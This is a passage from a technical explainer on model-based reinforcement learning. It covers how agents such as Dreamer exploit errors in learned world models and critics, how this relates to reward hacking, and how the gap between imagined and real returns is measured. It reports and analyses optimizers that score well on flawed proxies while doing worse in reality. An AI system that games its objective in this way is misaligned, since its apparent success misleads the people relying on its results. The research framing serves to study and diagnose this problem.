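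Limiting the set to good policies doesn't remove the reversed pairs, because the theorem also covers all policies within any fixed margin of the best return. It covers all nearly deterministic policies too. But if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best real return, choosing the worse one lowers the real return by at most 0.1, so the result for good policies is less alarming than it first appears.

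### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on an imperfect reward function and badly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) compares two reward functions in one environment, whereas the 2026 paper compares two transition models with one reward function. Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its return can never lower the true return. They find that essentially no useful stand-in reward meets this condition over the set of all stochastic policies.

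The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly to transition models. A policy's return is linear in the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the return, but it isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one of them affects where the agent is at every later step. The newer proof uses gradients, doesn't require linearity, and covers both problems.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that any reversal caused by a wrong transition model could have come from a wrong reward function instead. To construct such a reward function, count how often each of the two policies takes each action in each state of the real environment, with later visits discounted. Then set the reward for each state and action to the worse policy's count minus the better policy's. This reward is higher for what the worse policy does more often, so it ranks that policy above the better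 one.

A wrong reward function can rank policies in ways that no wrong transition model can. Suppose pressing button A always gives a reward of 1 and pressing button B always gives 0, regardless of the state. A wrong reward function that rewards B instead of A would rank "always press B" above "always press A". With the correct reward function, no wrong transition model could produce this ranking, because the rewards don't depend on the state.

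The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. For almost any such set, there is an unhackable reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. Transition models have no such general guarantee, but the paper's counterexample is harmless. In it, one policy earns the reward at every step, another never does, and a third falls in between. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so all are equivalent to the true one and none can mislead an agent choosing among the three.

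### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if the environment prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is impossible whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ measures the model's worst error. It is the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to the next state being in that set. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

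A two-state task shows why the limit can't be any higher. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step. The second gives none, and the agent can never leave it. In the environment, button A always keeps the agent in the first state, while button B sends it to the second with probability 0.01. The model swaps the effects of the two buttons. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A yields a return of 11 in the environment and always pressing B yields 10, while the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B. The model therefore overestimates B by exactly 1 and underestimates A by exactly 1, and any longer horizon would make both errors larger.

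The safety condition applies to the effective horizon, which the discount factor sets. An effective horizon of 11 corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. Cutting an imagined rollout to 11 steps doesn't satisfy the condition if a critic then adds rewards discounted at 0.99, because the effective horizon is then 100. By a simple approximation in the paper, a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is always safe, so a horizon of 100 with a tolerance ε of 1 requires an error δ of about 0.0001. Making the horizon ten times longer requires an error about a hundred times smaller.

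### What the theorems leave open

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. If the reversed pairs lie far from the path an actor follows from its initial policy, or differ only slightly, the actor may end up with a policy close to the best available. The theorem doesn't cover actor networks with fewer parameters than the table of action probabilities. These networks can't vary all the probabilities independently, so the policies they can represent contain no open subset. The proofs also don't extend to continuous states and actions, which are common in robot control.

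The safe horizon is often a weak guarantee because δ does not depend on how far apart two states are. Suppose a model predicts with certainty that a robot will reach one cell of a grid, but the robot reaches the cell next to it. A single error like this, anywhere in the task, makes δ equal to 1, the same value as if the model had predicted a cell on the far side of the grid. The safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is then only 2 steps.

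*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition that the 2026 paper builds on. It argues that the definition's condition is too restrictive, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it, and that a useful definition should also specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. For transition models, the tolerance ε partly answers this criticism by ignoring small reversals. But it still compares two policies and does not specify what level of real performance is acceptable.

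*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a study of how to repair learned models, accepts that exploitation is essentially unavoidable in an imperfect model, but adds that in practice it is concentrated where the model is uncertain because it has little data. This fits the results on simulated robots and the one-step task. The straight-line example is an exception, because its model had unlimited data and was still wrong at the action it rated highest.

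### Wrong transitions and wrong rewards

A world model can be wrong about where an action leads or how much reward a situation gives. In the one-step task, only the predicted position is wrong, since the reward rule, "reward equals position", is correct. An error in the reward model could produce the same numbers. Suppose the transition model correctly predicts that a push of 3 leads to a position of −3, but the reward network, trained only on pushes up to 1, has learned to output the size of the push. The actor again chooses a push of 3, for which the predicted reward is 3 and the actual reward is −3.

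Comparing predicted and real positions distinguishes the two cases, which the returns alone can't do. The remedies also differ, because giving the agent the true reward function would fix only the second case. The simulated robots in the work by Kurutach and colleagues already had the true reward function, and their policies still exploited the dynamics model. In VizDoom, too, the rule of one point per step survived was correct, and the errors were in the predicted fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behavior, accordingly lists the VizDoom case among flaws in the training environment, separately from flaws in the objective.

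Transition errors can do more damage than reward errors of a similar size. The return bound that Timor and colleagues derive implies that if every predicted reward is within 0.01 of the truth and γ is 0.99, the return can be off by at most 1. If the transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can be off by almost 50. In the two-state task, for example, the agent may have a 1% chance of falling into the state without reward, and if it does, it loses all the reward it would have received afterward. Learned rewards aren't safe either, because a reward network can be wrong by much more than 0.01 outside its training data.

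The two kinds of error can also combine. A reward network learns from real states, but during imagined training it scores states that the transition model predicts. The transition model may predict a state that could never occur in the environment, such as a robot arm halfway inside a table, and the recorded data contains no reward for such a state. The reward network may then give it a high score, even if both networks are accurate on their own data.

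Human feedback can make this exploitation worse if people are asked which imagined rollout does better at the task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the dynamics model lets an agent pass through walls. One rollout reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. People judging task performance may choose the shorter rollout, and a reward model trained on their answers would then reward the agent for exploiting the error in the dynamics model. If people are asked which rollout looks more realistic, they can reject the one that goes through the wall.

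Whether dynamics or reward errors matter more depends on the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes training robot policies in a generated-video model, with a separate vision-language model judging success. On tasks that involved different objects, a world model with no training on those tasks produced the least realistic video, and policy training in it raised the success rate by only 0.8%. Training in two versions with better predictions raised it by 13.8% and 33.4%. On another group of tasks, defined by different goals, the judge was less reliable and its errors limited the improvement. Improving only one of the two models can therefore leave the other as the main obstacle, though these results don't show whether the policies exploited the errors or learned little from poor rollouts.

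## How errors in the critic enter the policy

The actor trains on the critic's estimate of the rewards after a rollout ends, as well as on the learned dynamics and reward models. Rollouts end long before most tasks do. The first Dreamer imagines 15 steps, which cover 30 simulator steps, while its control tasks last 1,000. To swing up a pendulum, the agent has to build up speed before it earns any reward. If the rollout ends before any reward arrives, the predicted rewards are the same for every push and their gradient is zero.

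Without a critic, Dreamer was shortsighted because it counted only the rewards predicted within each rollout. Hafner and colleagues compared this version at several rollout lengths with the full agent and with the planner PlaNet, which also counts only predicted rewards. The full agent did well even with short rollouts. With 20-step rollouts, it beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. In the main comparison, PlaNet nearly matched Dreamer at walking, which brings rewards quickly (945 against 962), but scored 3 against Dreamer's 833 on the pendulum swing-up.

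Later versions of Dreamer rely on the critic even more. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues use rollouts of 16 steps and a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. A pole that stays up forever is worth 333, and the critic supplies 97% of its lambda-return, up from about 90% in the first Dreamer. The critic also supplies most of the difference between good and bad actions. A push that makes the pole fall after eight steps lowers the return by about 325, but at most 8 of that loss can appear in the rewards of a 16-step rollout.

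### How the critic inherits the model's errors

A critic that trains on imagined rollouts learns to predict returns in the model, including any that exist only there. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.01 for every step the cart spends near the left end of its track. Over a 16-step rollout, the false reward totals only about 0.16. But the critic's training targets include its own estimates for later states, so the false reward accumulates from one update to the next. The critic eventually overvalues staying at the left end by 0.01 × 333, or about 3.3. Training the critic more thoroughly doesn't help, because 3.3 is the correct value of those false rewards in the model.

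Short rollouts therefore limit how far errors build up within one trajectory, but not how far they build up in the critic. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the environment by

2γR / (1 − γ)² · ε

Here R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the average error in the model's transition probabilities on the states and actions that the policy visits in the environment. The bound doesn't include the length of the rollouts. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.997 makes the bound about 11 times larger for the same ε. Even a critic that matched the model's returns exactly could be wrong by as much as the bound.

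### How an overestimate spreads backward

A critic can also be wrong where the model is right. Imagine a corridor in which the agent moves one position at a time and every reward is 0, so every position has a true value of 0. All rollouts start at position 0 and last three steps, so they can reach position 3 only at the end. Before any training, the critic happens to output 10 for position 3 and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, each update sets a position's value to the reward plus the discounted value of the next position:

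| Updates | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |

After three updates, the critic assigns a high value to the whole corridor, and the actor learns to walk to its far end. No update corrects position 3, because the agent never imagines what happens after it. If rollouts were one step longer, training would move the critic's estimate for position 3 toward a reward of 0 plus the value of position 4, which is also 0. The error would disappear from position 3 and then from the other positions.

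An error in the critic's value for the last state of a k-step rollout adds γᵏ times that error to the value of the first state. For 16 steps and γ = 0.997, this is 95% of the error. A lambda-return with λ = 0.95 passes on only about 44% in the first update, but later updates bring the total to the same 95%. Dreamer's loss cannot correct the error at the last state, because the lambda-return there is the critic's own estimate.

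If the values were stored in a table, the error would stop at 10. But a neural network computes all its values from the same parameters, so raising the value of position 2 usually raises the value of position 3 too. Suppose the network's output for position 3 were always 5% higher than its output for position 2. Each round of updates would then multiply the error by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 500 rounds the error would grow from 10 to more than 2 billion.

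### The edge-of-reach problem

Position 3 is what *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls an edge-of-reach state. Some policy can reach such a state at the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it sooner. The paper is about offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. A common method fits a dynamics model to the dataset, generates rollouts of a few steps from recorded states, and trains a SAC agent on them. This method fails without further changes. Researchers had blamed the failure on errors in the dynamics model and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain.

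Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. If model errors were the only problem, performance should have improved, or at least not dropped. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that 100 is expert performance. The dataset names indicate the skill of the policies that produced the recordings, and the last column shows results for RAVL, a remedy that changes how the agent uses its critics.

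| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics | True dynamics with RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker, medium | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115 | 8 | 104 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108 | 85 | 109 |

The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the penalty falls to zero. The penalty had apparently kept the actor away from edge-of-reach states by accident, because these states tend to lie far from the data, where a learned model is also uncertain. The half-cheetah was affected much less than the other two bodies, so short rollouts don't always cause a collapse.

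This experiment rules out model error as the cause only when the dynamics are true. For learned dynamics, Sims and colleagues compared the critics' values with the model's rewards. With a learned model and no penalty, the critics' estimates on the walker grew beyond 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, real returns of that size would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the true environment. The actor wasn't collecting false rewards from the model, so the high values must have come from bootstrapping.

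Sims and colleagues showed the cause more directly in a small task, where an agent moves a point around a plane, starting inside a square. They trained the agent with the true dynamics but used rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for states where the critic had no training. After about 160 rounds it was reaching these edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values at those states alone, which were only 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task.

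Most Dreamer agents are partly protected from critic errors because they keep acting in the environment. If the actor steers toward an overvalued state and reaches it, the state enters the dataset, later rollouts start from it, and further training can correct the critic's estimate. Dreamer 4 lacks this correction because it trains entirely on recordings.

An offline version of DreamerV2, which learns from images, provides limited evidence of the problem. Using the lowest estimate from five critics raised its average score over eight datasets from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain given how much the scores varied between runs. The change helped more on some narrow datasets, such as walking data from a medium policy (34 to 49), but lowered the score on two datasets with more varied data.

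### Where to switch from model to critic

Longer rollouts leave fewer states at the edge of reach and give the critic's estimate less weight. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds the same kind of overestimation in a Bayesian version of the critic's update, and argues that long rollouts become necessary once an agent stops penalizing uncertainty. But prediction errors also build up over more steps in longer rollouts.

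Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, let this choice vary from one rollout to another. They add a gate g between 0 and 1 to DreamerV3's lambda-return:

target = r + γ · [(1 − λg) · v(s′) + λg · target at s′]

With g = 1, this is the ordinary lambda-return. With g = 0, the target stops at the next state and uses the critic's estimate there, and the actor's and critic's losses exclude imagined states beyond that point.

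Two extra networks control the gate. One learns to predict the change from each recorded latent state to the next. The other learns to remove noise from these states, which shows the direction in which such states become more common. Together the networks assign an arrow to each point in the latent space. At each step of a rollout, the program estimates how strongly the arrows spread apart and subtracts this from a running total. In the hard version, g drops to 0 once the total falls below a threshold, while in the soft version it falls gradually.

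Ending a rollout early helps only if the critic is more reliable than the rest of the rollout. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of the next state by 10 and everything else is accurate. With γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, the ordinary lambda-return is too high by about 0.5. If the gate ends the rollout at that state, the target is too high by almost 10.

Gupta and Lee trained each agent ten times per task. When the task was to make a cheetah run, the final score was 653 with ordinary DreamerV3, 790 with the hard gate and 816 with the soft gate. For a running walker, the scores were 667 with DreamerV3, 744 with the hard gate and 723 with the soft gate. The hard gate also raised the score from 823 to 924 on turning an object with a finger. All versions finished with about the same score on walking and the Atari game *Pong*.

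The gate may explain only a small part of these gains. In one cheetah experiment, the agent left the noise-removal network out of the gate calculation, so the running total never reached the threshold and the agent used all 14 steps of every rollout. It still averaged 798 over the last fifth of training, compared with 832 for an agent that used the full calculation and kept about 6 steps. Merely training the extra networks seems to help, perhaps because they share an optimizer and a limit on gradient size with the world model.

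Cutting every rollout at a fixed five or six steps did not match the hard gate's performance, so shorter rollouts alone don't explain the results. But Gupta and Lee did not measure whether the gate closes where the model is wrong or where the critic is accurate.

### What each kind of actor takes from the critic

The same critic error can affect pathwise and REINFORCE actors quite differently, because a pathwise actor uses the critic's slope, while a REINFORCE actor uses the critic's values in both the return and the baseline.

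A critic that overestimates every state's value by 100 does not change the pathwise gradient. It also does not change REINFORCE's average update, because it raises the return by nearly the same amount for every action. The exception is a task that can end early. When a rollout ends, its return includes no critic estimate after that point, so actions that end the episode look up to 100 worse relative to other actions than they are.

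An error in the baseline alone does not change the policy gradient on average, because the baseline is the same for every action. But suppose the critic overestimates the value of the rollout's last state by 5, and only some actions lead to that state. With DreamerV3's settings, the error adds about 2.2 to the advantage of those actions, and REINFORCE makes them more likely.

This last error may have no effect on the pathwise actor if it is constant throughout a region. The same is true of a false reward that is flat on either side of a threshold. By contrast, a small ripple in the critic, like the ripple in the dynamics model, hardly affects REINFORCE but can reverse a pathwise gradient.

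Switching to REINFORCE therefore protects Dreamer from small, rapid errors in the critic's slope, but not from a broad region of overvalued states. The edge-of-reach problem produces such regions because bootstrapping spreads the overestimate at the edge to all the states that lead there.

### Training the critic on recorded rewards

DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded sequences, with a loss weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added this loss for environments where rewards are hard to predict. Its targets are lambda-returns computed from the recorded rewards. The estimates of later value in these targets are the imagined returns of rollouts that start from the recorded states.

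In the cart example, the recorded rewards don't contain the false 0.01 per step, so this loss pulls the critic's estimate down, but only partly. Suppose the imagined target for a state is 13 and the recorded one is 0. If the critic is trained on both equally often, its estimate settles at their weighted average, (1 × 13 + 0.3 × 0) / 1.3 = 10. The recorded target probably contains some of the error too, because the imagined returns used to compute it include the false reward.

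Recorded rewards can't correct the critic's value estimates for states that the agent has only imagined. They also come from actions chosen by earlier versions of the actor, which may have behaved differently. Imagined returns partly make up for this because they come from the current actor, but they reintroduce the world model's errors.

DreamerV3 stabilizes the critic in two other ways. The critic's output weights start at zero, so it doesn't begin with large random values such as the 10 in the corridor. A term in its loss keeps it close to a slowly moving average of its past parameters. This slows the feedback that makes overestimates grow, but an average of past critics contains no new information about which values are wrong.

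### Taking the lower of two critics

Many agents, including the SAC agents in the edge-of-reach experiments, train two critics from different random starting points and use the lower estimate in their targets. Suppose each critic is independently 4 too high or 4 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is then too high only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single critic. But it is also 2 too low on average, so the actor may avoid good states on which the critics disagree.

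Two critics were not enough to prevent the collapse with true dynamics. RAVL, the remedy from Sims and colleagues, uses the lowest estimate from 10 critics, or 30 on one dataset, and trains the critics to differ from one another. In the example above, all ten would be too high only about once in 1,000 cases. In the point-in-a-plane task, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowered the estimates where that was needed. Using 100 critics instead of two increased the running time by only about 1%.

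Adding critics doesn't remove an error they all share. Critics trained on the same imagined rollouts all learn the same false reward at the left end of the track, so they all overvalue that end by about 3.3, and so does their minimum. The minimum also doesn't give a pathwise actor a better slope, because its slope at any state is the slope of whichever critic is lowest there.

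## Measuring the gap between imagined and realized returns

A policy that exploits its model or critic earns less in the environment than the agent predicts, so the direct test is to compare the two returns. For a policy π, the gap is

gap(π) = imagined return of π − realized return of π

where both returns start from the same states, use the same discount factor and cover the same number of steps. A positive gap means that the prediction was too optimistic. (Some papers subtract in the other order, so optimism appears there as a negative number.)

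### Running the comparison

For an agent like Dreamer, the measurement takes five steps.

1. Freeze the actor, the world model and the critic.
2. Run the actor in the environment and choose start states from these episodes. Encode the images and actions up to each one into a latent state.
3. From each latent state, imagine several rollouts of H steps and average their returns, since the actor and the model both contain randomness.
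4. From the same real states, run the actor for H steps and then on to the end of the episode. A simulator can restore a saved state and repeat this. On a real robot, the rest of the recorded episode has to serve as the only realized rollout.
5. Compare the rewards over the first H steps. Then add the critic's discounted estimate to the imagined return and the remaining discounted rewards to the realized return, and compare again.

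The two comparisons in the last step can give very different results. Suppose a pole stays up for 50 steps and then falls, while the agent imagines 15 steps with γ = 0.99 and its critic outputs 100 for the last state. Over 15 steps, the imagined and realized returns are both 14, so a test that leaves out the critic shows no gap. With the critic's estimate included, the imagined return is 100, while the realized return over all 50 steps is 39.5, a gap of 60.5.

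A test that includes the critic needs long episodes. If a critic treats a task as endless, with γ = 0.997 and a reward of 1 per step, its correct output is about 333. If the recording stops 500 steps later, the discounted sum of the recorded rewards is about 259, so a perfect critic looks too optimistic. Choosing start states early in long episodes reduces this error.

Differences in start states can also create a gap. Dreamer's training rollouts begin from varied stored states. In a pendulum task, for example, the pendulum is already upright in many of these states, whereas a real episode begins with it hanging down. The average imagined return during training can therefore exceed the average episode return even if the model is perfect.

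### Finding the source of the gap

Replacing the learned parts one at a time with real data shows how much each contributes to the gap. This requires computing two more returns along the real trajectory.

| Return | States | Rewards for H steps | Value after H steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | imagined | predicted | critic |
| With real transitions | real | predicted | critic |
| With real transitions and rewards | real | real | critic |
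| Realized | real | real | real rewards |

The drops from each row to the next are the parts of the gap caused by the dynamics model, the reward model and the critic, in that order, and they add up to the gap. In the earlier one-step task, a push of 3 had an imagined reward of 3 and a real reward of −3. When the dynamics model was wrong, scoring the real outcome with the reward model gives −3, so the dynamics model accounts for the whole gap of 6. When the reward model was wrong, scoring the real outcome with it still gives 3, so the reward model accounts for the whole gap.

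The share of the gap attributed to each component can depend on the order in which the components are replaced. Suppose the reward network scores the impossible arm position from earlier, halfway inside a table, at 10 instead of 0. Using the real transition or correcting the imagined state's reward would each remove the error, so whichever component is replaced first is assigned the full 10. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages over both orders and assigns 5 to each.

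Measuring the critic's share of the gap requires a further test, because a critic trained on imagined rollouts may accurately predict returns that are wrong only because the model is wrong. Continuing the imagined rollout for several hundred steps gives the return that the critic was supposed to predict. If the critic's estimate matches this imagined return but the realized return is lower, the model is at fault. If the estimate is higher than the imagined return, the critic is wrong.

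*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley value to individual time steps. The method starts from one recorded real trajectory and, at each step, can use either the recorded transition or the model's prediction. Once a rollout leaves the recorded trajectory, the model generates the rest. A step's share of the return gap is the average change in return from switching between the two options at that step, over all combinations of choices at the other steps. Since 1,000 steps have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, the method first measures large blocks of steps, discards those with almost no effect, and subdivides the rest.

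In a test on the video game *Pong*, the unmodified game stood in for the world model, and a version with occasional black frames stood in for the real environment. A policy that scored 21 in the first scored 15 in the second. Only two of the 15 black frames had caused the loss. The first came at step 536, but the policy did not lose the point until about step 600, so checking only the frames just before the lost point would have missed it.

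The team also tested DIAMOND, a learned world model that generates game frames. Over 48 *Pong* runs, it overpredicted the return by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without its horizon. In the 14 runs that already had a gap at 100 steps, inserting an average of 2.7 real transitions into the imagined rollout was enough to restore the real outcome. Inserting them at the steps with the largest errors in the predicted image required an average of 6. In one rollout, the model wrongly predicted that the ball would pass the opponent at step 66, and inserting one real transition at step 61 corrected the score.

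### A bound with separate terms for rewards and dynamics

If the errors of the two models are known, they limit how large the gap can be. Timor and colleagues prove that for deterministic dynamics and a shared start state,

size of gap ≤ e_r / (1 − γ) + e_f · γ · L_r · (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ · L_f · (1 + L_π))]

Here e_r is the largest error in a predicted reward, and e_f is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. L_f, L_r and L_π are the most that the next state, the reward and the action can change per unit change in their inputs. The bound covers the full discounted return and does not use a critic.

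The proof compares the imagined and real trajectories step by step. Both start at the same state, so the distance d between them is initially 0. At each step, d is multiplied by at most L_f · (1 + L_π), because both the state and the actor's response to it differ, and the model then adds a new error of at most e_f. The rewards differ by at most L_r · (1 + L_π) · d because the states and actions differ, plus at most e_r from the reward model's own error. Adding up the discounted differences gives the two terms.

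With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = L_π = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. If both errors are 0.01, the reward error contributes at most 0.1 to the gap and the dynamics error at most 1.8. The dynamics error has a larger multiplier because it persists and grows along the trajectory.

The bound requires γ · L_f · (1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which rules out many control tasks. The leaning pole from earlier, s′ = 1.2s + 0.5a, has L_f = 1.2, so at γ = 0.99 the condition fails for any actor, even a = −0.8s, which stabilizes the pole. The formula uses only the size of the actor's response, so a response that corrects a lean counts the same as one that makes it worse.

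Timor and colleagues tested the bound in 525 configurations, 150 with synthetic environments and 375 with a standard linear control problem. It held in every one, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 overall, 29 on the control problem and 286 on the synthetic environments. In a few configurations, the gap exceeded 99% of the bound, so lowering the bound by even 1% would have made it fail. Where its conditions hold, the bound is a reliable upper limit but a poor estimate of the gap. For a Dreamer agent, nobody knows the largest errors or the true L_f, and measuring the gap directly is easier.

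### When a gap points to exploitation

A positive gap shows that the prediction was too high, but optimization may not be the cause, since the model may overestimate returns for every policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on fixed action sequences from four robot policies, so the actions could not adapt to the models' errors. The baseline model still overestimated success, often by showing a completed grasp where the real attempt had failed. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated the success of robot policies, especially weaker ones. *GroundedDream* notes that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can predict success too often when a policy departs from them.

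Other world models underestimate how well policies perform. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that predicted success rates were lower than real ones for eight versions of a robot policy. A policy can still exploit a model's errors when the gap is negative, because other errors can lower its predicted return by more than it gains.

Chance affects measured success rates more when there are few episodes. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points after 10 episodes and still about 5 points after 120.

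A critic can also lag behind the actor. It may underestimate returns after an update that improves the actor and overestimate them after a harmful one, because it still predicts the old return. *Dream-MPC* compares critic estimates with average discounted returns from 100 evaluation episodes as agents learn to make a simulated dog run. The critic of one agent, TD-MPC2, overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them at the end. Lag is one possible reason. Another is that TD-MPC2 acts by planning, while its critic estimates the return of a separate policy network.

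The telling sign of exploitation is a gap that widens as training continues in a fixed model while the realized return stalls or falls. Suppose a policy's returns develop like this:

| Policy updates | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 200 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 400 | 110 | 40 | 70 |

The gap more than doubles over the first 100 updates, but this is not a concern because the policy is improving and the imagined return is about 11% too high at both the start and end of this period. After 200 updates, training raises the imagined return by another 30 but lowers the realized return by 20. Kurutach and colleagues observed this pattern on a swimmer task, within individual rounds of policy training.

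Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy that was not trained in the model helps separate the effect of optimization from the model's general optimism. If the reference policy also earns 60 in the environment but has a gap of 7, the model's usual error does not explain 13 of the trained policy's gap of 20 at that level. The reference policy should visit similar states, however. Because the model's training data came from the agent's own behavior, the model may be less accurate for an outside policy, and the comparison would then hide exploitation.

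### Strong agents with weak models in *Pong*

A world model's accuracy can depend heavily on which policy uses it. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that learn from imagined rollouts, froze their final world models, and ran each model with an outside policy that had learned in the real game. In the resulting rollouts, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason, and paddles disappeared or ignored the actions. The same models produced visually consistent rollouts when run with their own agents' policies.

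They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning procedure, and tested each policy over 20 episodes of the real game. Scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

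The result held beyond *Pong*. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this test because it required too much computation. Each result comes from a single training run, so the individual scores are uncertain, but the overall decline is consistent across the four methods.

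These scores measure only realized returns, so they show that a model that supported a strong agent could not train a new one on its own, but not why. The new policy may have exploited the frozen model's errors to score highly in it, or the model may have been too poor for the policy to learn from. The second explanation seems likely for STORM, whose model often failed to respond to the player's actions. Measuring the new policies' imagined returns would help to distinguish the two, because exploitation requires a high imagined return alongside the low real one.

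Lu and colleagues suggest that the model in such agents mainly produces extra data close to the current policy's behavior, and that fresh experience keeps correcting the model. To test this, they froze the models at different stages and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER declined less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no steady trend. Constant updating therefore explains only part of the difference.

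For the original agents, a small gap would show that the model is accurate in the states the current policy visits, but it would be weak evidence of the model's overall quality. The equilibrium in Murphy's game also requires accuracy only in those states.

The small average gap that *Dream-MPC* found on the two-link pendulum is of this kind. The paper concludes only that the policy "may not exploit" the model, and adds that models for other tasks may be less accurate. The agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, so a small difference in points could still be a large fraction of the return. Positive and negative differences can also cancel in an average. The result is evidence against large, consistent optimism on one task, over the horizon the agent used.

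### Small gaps and wrong rankings

Even when the gap is small, the model can produce the reversed rankings that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes. If two policies earn returns of 10 and 9.8 and the model predicts 9.8 and 10, each prediction is off by only 0.2, but optimizing in the model will select the worse policy.

Researchers who use world models to evaluate robot policies measure rankings as well as gaps. The Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights ranking errors by the real difference in success rate. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across policies. With only two policies, ranking them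 in the wrong order gives an MMRV of 0.05 if their real success rates are 85% and 80%, and 0.55 if they are 85% and 30%.

None of these measures replaces the gap, because a world model that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would still have perfect correlations and an MMRV of 0. The Veo simulator, for example, ranked its eight policies accurately but underestimated their success. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for eight robot policies, each run from the same 300 start states in a world model and a conventional simulator. The world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. A comparison model had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, so it would be least reliable for choosing among the best candidates.

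Imagined and real success rates can also agree closely for physical robots. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two policies on each of three tasks, using 120 real and 120 imagined rollouts per policy on each task, and started each imagined rollout from the first images of a real one. The success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But the team made this comparison before training any policy in the model by reinforcement learning, so the agreement doesn't guarantee that the model will still rank policies correctly once they have been optimized against it. Policies with very different abilities are also easier to rank than successive versions of one policy, which may differ by only a point or two.

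A world model can predict how often policies succeed without predicting where they fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether policies fail at the same stage of a task in a world model as they do in reference runs. Of seven world models, the one that best matched the success rates had a correlation of 0.597 for success rates but only 0.052 for where different policies failed. Two sets of reference runs agreed with each other at 0.942 and 0.903 on these measures, so random variation can't explain the model's low figures. A policy trained in such a model might learn to avoid failures that occur only in the model and ignore those that occur outside it.

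### Why prediction error is a poor substitute

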